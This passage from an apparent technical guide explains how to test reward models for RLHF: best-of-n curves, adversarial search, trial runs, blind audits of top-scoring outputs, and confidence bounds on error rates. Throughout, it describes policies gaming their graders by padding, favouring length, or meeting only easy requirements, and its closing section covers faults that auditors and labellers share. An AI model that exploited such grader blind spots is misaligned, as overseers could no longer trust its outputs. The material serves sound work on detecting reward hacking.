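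- **Look at the weakest category.** Frick and colleagues found that the correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to a reward model's worst categories. With nine policies the gain could be chance, but a policy can exploit one weak area however good the average is. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) also suggests leaderboards that look for shortcomings instead of averaging them away.

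### Best-of-n curves

A best-of-n curve applies some optimisation without training a policy. The builder samples N responses to each prompt, ranks them with the grader and obtains gold scores, from people or a stronger grader. Sorting the responses from lowest to highest grader score, the expected gold score of best-of-n is

Σ [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × gold score of response i,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that response i has the highest grader score among n responses drawn from the N. One set of samples therefore gives the whole curve. The gold labels can also be concentrated where they matter, because with N = 1,000 and n = 100, the top 30 responses carry 96% of the weight.

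A curve that rises and then falls shows that the grader overrates some of the responses it can choose from. Frick and colleagues saw this with many reward models on programming problems, using up to 32 responses. On the same problems, a baseline that always preferred the longer answer was right only 31% of the time, so a grader that favored length would often choose worse answers.

A curve that keeps rising is less conclusive. In the running example, where the reference policy pads one answer in a thousand, a padded answer wins on only 3% of prompts at n = 32, but on 63% at n = 1,000. The curve also can't reveal faults that never appear in the N samples. Since best-of-n depends only on ranking, a grader can pass this test and still produce a poor policy in training, as Malik and colleagues found with the mismatched reward models.

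### Adversarial search and a trial run

An adversarial search such as Adv-RM takes more work, because the builder has to train an attacker. A successful attack proves that the grader has a fault, but not that a policy would find it in ordinary training. The size of the fault gives some indication of whether it would. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, an output type that the grader overrates by 3 points could dominate the optimal policy if the reference policy writes it more than about once in 10 trillion outputs. A real training run may stop long before it reaches the optimal policy.

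A trial run shows what answers the policy learns to give when it is trained against the grader. The builder trains the intended policy with the planned prompts and KL penalty, and saves checkpoints. People who haven't seen the grader's scores then compare each checkpoint's answers with the reference policy's. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is about five percentage points.

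The trial has to be as long as the planned run, because a short trial can end before a rare fault becomes visible. Shang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed training time, errors on sufficiently rare outputs have a negligible effect on training. But the outputs' required probability shrinks exponentially as training time increases, so their theorem doesn't contradict the earlier calculation that a fault in one answer per thousand could take over 96% of outputs.

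Trial runs are also noisy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the results of such runs may depend on the algorithm, the policy's architecture, the compute spent and other settings. A bad result could come from the optimiser instead of the data. Training a second policy with the same settings against a stronger grader can help show which. If both policies deteriorate, the training settings are the first thing to check. If only the first does, the original grader is the likelier cause. Repeating each run with another random seed would make the comparison more reliable.

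### Auditing the highest-scoring outputs

Average win rates can hide a serious error in a small share of outputs, so the builder should also inspect what the optimised policy writes when the grader is most pleased with it:

1. Freeze the policy, its sampling settings and the mix of prompts. Define a serious error before anyone reads the outputs.
2. Draw 300 prompts at random. Sample ten responses to each from the optimised policy and keep the one the grader scores highest. Choosing within each prompt avoids comparing scores between prompts, which can be meaningless for reward models trained on pairs.
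3. Draw another 300 prompts and sample one ordinary response to each, to see what users would normally receive.
4. Hide the scores, add some responses with known errors, and give everything to reviewers who did not label the training data. They need enough time and the means to check claims.
5. For each serious error, identify the feature that may have earned the high score, search other outputs for it and collect new comparisons that isolate it.

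Reading outputs together often makes a pattern obvious. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. One apology might look harmless, but a reviewer reading many responses would soon notice the repetition. The paper also found that a policy's internal representations of eight overoptimised responses differed markedly from those of eight normal ones. Grouping outputs by these representations could help reviewers find patterns faster, though the evidence is limited because the comparison covered only sixteen responses.

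If a fraction p of outputs contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in n independent outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If a reviewer finds no serious errors in 300 outputs, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 1%. A single serious error among the 300 raises the bound to 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000 outputs with no serious errors. At five minutes per output, reading 300 takes 25 hours and reading 3,000 takes 250.

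The calculation applies only to the kind of output that the reviewers sampled. The first 300 responses in the audit give a bound for the best of ten, and the second 300 give one for ordinary outputs. The responses within each set must also be independent. If the 300 responses came from only 30 prompts, with a correlation of 0.3 between errors on the same prompt, they would provide only as much information as about 81 independent responses, and the bound would be 3.7%.

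Reviewers learn little about the optimised policy by auditing the reference policy in the same way. In the running example, a sample of 300 reference outputs has a 74% chance of containing no padded answers, although the optimised policy pads 96% of its answers. Training can multiply the odds of such a fault by 22,000. Reviewers who inspected only the reference policy would therefore need to read about 6.5 million outputs without finding the fault to conclude that it affects at most 1% of the optimised policy's outputs.

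The bound also no longer holds once the policy changes. More training or a new way of selecting outputs, such as best-of-16, can make an undetected error common. A new checkpoint needs a new sample, as does the same checkpoint with different prompts or sampling settings.

### Tracing symptoms to the data

Each symptom in the table below has more than one possible cause, so the middle column gives only a first hypothesis.

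| Symptom | Likely fault in the data | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises while independent judgement falls | Too few examples of something the grader overrates, or labels that reward it | Stop training and read the top-scoring outputs. If the original labellers would have caught the fault, label pairs from the current policy. If not, change the instructions or the labellers. |
| Length rises with score | Longer responses won too many comparisons | Compare quality at equal lengths. Add pairs in which a shorter response wins, and some in which extra length is useful. |
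| Graders disagree more | The policy now writes outputs unlike the training data | Label the outputs with the most disagreement, plus a random sample. |
| Many outputs tie at the maximum | Too few comparisons between strong responses, or criteria that are too easy | Check whether the outputs are equally good. If not, label close pairs or add harder criteria. |
| Score stalls when outputs meet only the easier of two requirements | Too much credit for partial success | Add pairs in which a complete answer beats a partial one, or reward only complete answers. |
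| Accuracy is high but the policy barely improves | Prompts or a base model that don't match the policy's | Retrain the grader from the policy's base model, using the policy's prompts. |

An increase in response length is sometimes justified, because some questions need longer answers. But people tend to prefer longer responses, so human approval alone can't show whether the added length is an improvement. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* notes that many evaluations now control for length.

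Low disagreement between graders is not reassuring, because they may share the same fault. When the risk of reward hacking is high, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recommends using ensembles or updating the reward model during training, and advises against having the policy score itself.

The row on partial success comes from another experiment by Shang and colleagues, who trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on prompts with two formatting requirements. When one requirement was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the policy only when it met both could teach both, as long as it sometimes did so by chance. When the requirements were about equally difficult, both schemes usually worked.

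### Errors that auditors share with labellers

None of these tests can detect an error that the auditors would also make. If labellers consistently mistake useless references for careful research, and the people who judge the trial run do the same, padded answers will pass every test from held-out accuracy to the final audit. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that when reward models are tested through the policies they train, human approval is both the training and the evaluation signal, so failures in training and evaluation are correlated.

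Larger samples don't solve this. If reviewers recognise a fraction s of serious errors, a clean audit of 300 outputs bounds their rate at about 1%/s. That is 2% if reviewers recognise half the errors and 10% if they recognise a tenth. If they recognise none, no number of outputs gives a bound. The errors added in step 4 of the audit can be used to estimate s, but only for errors the builder already knows how to make.

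The problem is especially serious for research advice, which may sound convincing to an expert and still lead nowhere. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of its research agenda, calls for a reward-modelling benchmark for such advice, and AISI says it knows of no prior work on this question. It wants researchers to validate the benchmark empirically and show that scores don't simply rise as models improve generally through more compute and training on checkable tasks. Otherwise, a higher score might mean only that the grader had become better at mathematics or programming.

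AISI also suggests benchmarks in which the judge can't see everything that an AI agent does. The researchers can, so they can measure how often the judge misses something important. A builder could apply the same idea to advice by collecting old research proposals whose results are now known and showing auditors only what was available beforehand. Suppose the auditors approve 40 of 100 seriously flawed proposals. They would have caught 60% of them, so a clean audit of 300 outputs would support a bound of 1.7% instead of 1%. The builder would have to separate flawed proposals from sound ones that failed through bad luck. An optimised policy might also produce flaws that are harder to spot than those in the old proposals.
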